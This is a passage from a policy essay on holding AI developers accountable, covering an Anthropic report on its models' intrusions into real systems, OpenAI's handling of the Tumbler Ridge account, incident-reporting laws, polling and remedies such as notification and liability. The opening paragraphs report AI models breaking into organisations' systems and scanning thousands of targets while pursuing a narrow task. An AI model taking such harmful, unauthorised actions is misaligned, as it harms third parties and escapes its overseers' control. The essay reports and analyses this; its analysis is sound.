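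Anthropic also judged the case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The report attributes the first three incidents, and another that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests, to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic did not blame only its partner's configuration error, and it also planned an independent review by METR.

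This analysis matters most to people who want to know whether Claude is safe. An organisation that Claude broke into has more practical concerns, such as which data the model read, what it changed, and who will pay for the clean-up. Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties, but it had to decide who counted as affected, including whether the owners of the 9,000 scanned targets did. Scanning alone may do no damage, but some of those owners would probably want to know that it happened.

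An organisation seeking compensation would have to negotiate with Anthropic or go to court. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and neither Anthropic nor its partner meant the models to reach real systems, so a negligence claim would probably be more promising. The two companies the organisation might sue hold much of the evidence, including the transcripts and the test configuration. The organisation is still in a much better position than the families in Minab, because the company responsible has admitted what happened and an ordinary court can hear the claim.

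### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its systems flagged the user's conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, and its earlier decision then became public.

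The company later told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and set up a direct contact with them. It added that it would have reported the account under the new rules. A report might still not have prevented the killings, because the police might not have found grounds to act.

The people most affected by OpenAI's decision could not have appealed it, because they did not know they were in danger. It might have helped to get a second opinion from someone outside the company, such as a threat-assessment specialist who could see the conversations and was free to disagree.

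A lower threshold for reporting users to the police also harms people. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one of those users is planning an attack. If it reports all of them, the police will investigate 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. Those people have a decision to appeal against, provided they learn who reported them and why. OpenAI's new criteria therefore make a fair procedure for users more important, even if they also make the public safer.

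### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply, partly by sending the EU's AI Office documents about their safety measures. The Act lets the European Commission fine these developers from August 2026.

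The Act also lets anyone who believes that someone has broken it complain to a national authority, and lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit or welfare. These rights would have helped a Robodebt recipient, but they do little for someone who objects to the release of a frontier model, because a release is not a decision about an individual and a complaint does not oblige the authority to stop the release.

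Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and gives the public a way to report incidents. But only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. The definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach of a company's database might not count.

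New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows higher fines for repeat violations. It also relies on the attorney general for enforcement and gives injured people no new right to sue.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, is using older powers against unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents that no affected person could get, including records of safety incidents. But individuals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the agency decides which cases to pursue.

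| Law | Who receives incident reports | What an affected person can do under it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and national authorities | Complain to an authority, and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | Report an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office | No new right to sue |
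| Federal Trade Commission Act | No routine reporting | Complain to the agency |

These laws create a forum that the companies did not choose, which embedded evaluators cannot provide. But under these laws, affected people mostly serve as sources of information for regulators. The main way for an injured person to get a remedy is still ordinary liability law, which is older than all of these laws except where some countries have updated it.

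### What the public thinks

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll from October 2026. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts surveyed. Since experts and the public gave such similar answers, ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for the distrust.

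About six in ten adults also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Moving decisions from companies to a public agency might therefore make those decisions more accountable but no more popular. Both surveys were too early or too general to show whether embedded evaluators have changed public opinion. The experiments on content moderation give reason to doubt that the evaluators will have much effect, because most people will judge the companies by what their models do.

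### Why individual appeals do not carry over

An appeal requires a decision about a particular person. When a welfare recipient disputes her debt or a photographer disputes the removal of his picture, a reviewer can change the result for that person without changing it for anyone else. An appeal against a model's release is a request to change policy for everyone, because withholding the model from one worried person would not protect that person from the cyberattacks or unemployment it might cause.

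If every exposed person had such a right, a handful of the world's eight billion people could delay any release. Grant and Keohane illustrated this problem with petrol buyers and OPEC. The right would also be unfair to the people a model could help, such as patients waiting for a treatment it might speed up, since a delay affects them too.

But this argument covers only part of what the companies do. They also suspend accounts, report users to the police and run tests that damage other people's computers. These actions affect identifiable people, who can reasonably expect an explanation, a chance to respond and a remedy. A company should not refuse them an appeal just because it cannot offer one to everyone in the world.

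For the release itself, affected people need some substitute. The easiest is for the company to give its reasons publicly. In OpenAI's own definition, which Constantin summarises, a safety claim should be specific enough to test against evidence and should state its assumptions and limits. If a company publishes such claims before a release, experts can challenge them on behalf of people who lack the time or knowledge to do so. METR's criticism of the February risk report shows that such challenges can expose weak arguments. But the company can ignore the criticism, so a useful rule would also require it to answer in writing before the release.

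Notifying the people harmed would clearly have helped in the 2026 intrusions. Many countries already require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their data, but an organisation cannot report a break-in it does not know about. A developer whose model caused the break-in may be the only party that knows. The law could require the developer to notify both the victims and the regulator directly within days. Early notices will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, and the developer would have to correct them, but these errors would do much less harm than leaving a system exposed for seven months.

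Independent investigation can establish facts that the company missed or would rather not find. Accident investigators in aviation can demand records whether or not the airline agrees, whereas METR got its access by agreement, and an agreement can exclude important records. Victims would benefit especially from an investigator with legal powers if they could submit questions and use the findings in court. The main difficulty is finding enough people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies for money or future jobs.

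Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works badly for the largest risks. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $1 billion. It could therefore profit from a release whose expected harm is ten times its expected liability. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but probably no insurer could cover all of it. Liability also comes only after the harm, so it is a poor remedy if many people die.

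A citizen panel, a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and then give a view, could be involved earlier. Its members would be poorly placed to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is valid, but better placed to judge how much risk the public should accept in return for which benefits, since technical expertise gives engineers no special authority on that question. A panel in one country would not represent everyone exposed, and a company that ran its own could choose the questions and ignore the answers, leaving the members with little influence. A panel would be worth more if a public body convened it and the company had to follow its advice or explain publicly why it would not.

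### How much secrecy the companies need

All of these substitutes depend on information that the companies partly want to keep secret. Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The first reason is very strong. A full account of how a model found a way to attack a power grid would be dangerous, and the people affected do not need the technical details of the attack.

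The commercial reason is weaker but has some merit. If a company had to reveal its best training methods whenever it admitted a risk, it would have a motive to look for fewer risks. Rivals with poorer safeguards could also use the methods, which is part of Anthropic's case for the redactions in METR's November report. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, so outsiders cannot tell from the explanation alone which motive led to a particular redaction.

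Neither reason justifies secrecy about whether an incident happened, whom it harmed, how long it lasted or what the company did about it. Anthropic published most of this about the four intrusions without giving attackers much help. The rule that bars Transluce from publishing results on models used only inside OpenAI is harder to defend in full. Such models can also harm outsiders, since one of the models involved in the intrusions was an internal research model. A short statement that a serious problem exists would reveal much less than the test results.

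Someone other than the company could also check the redactions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so at least one body besides management can compare them with the redacted version. A law could require evaluators to send the unredacted report to a regulator with the power to restore any passage the company cut without good reason.
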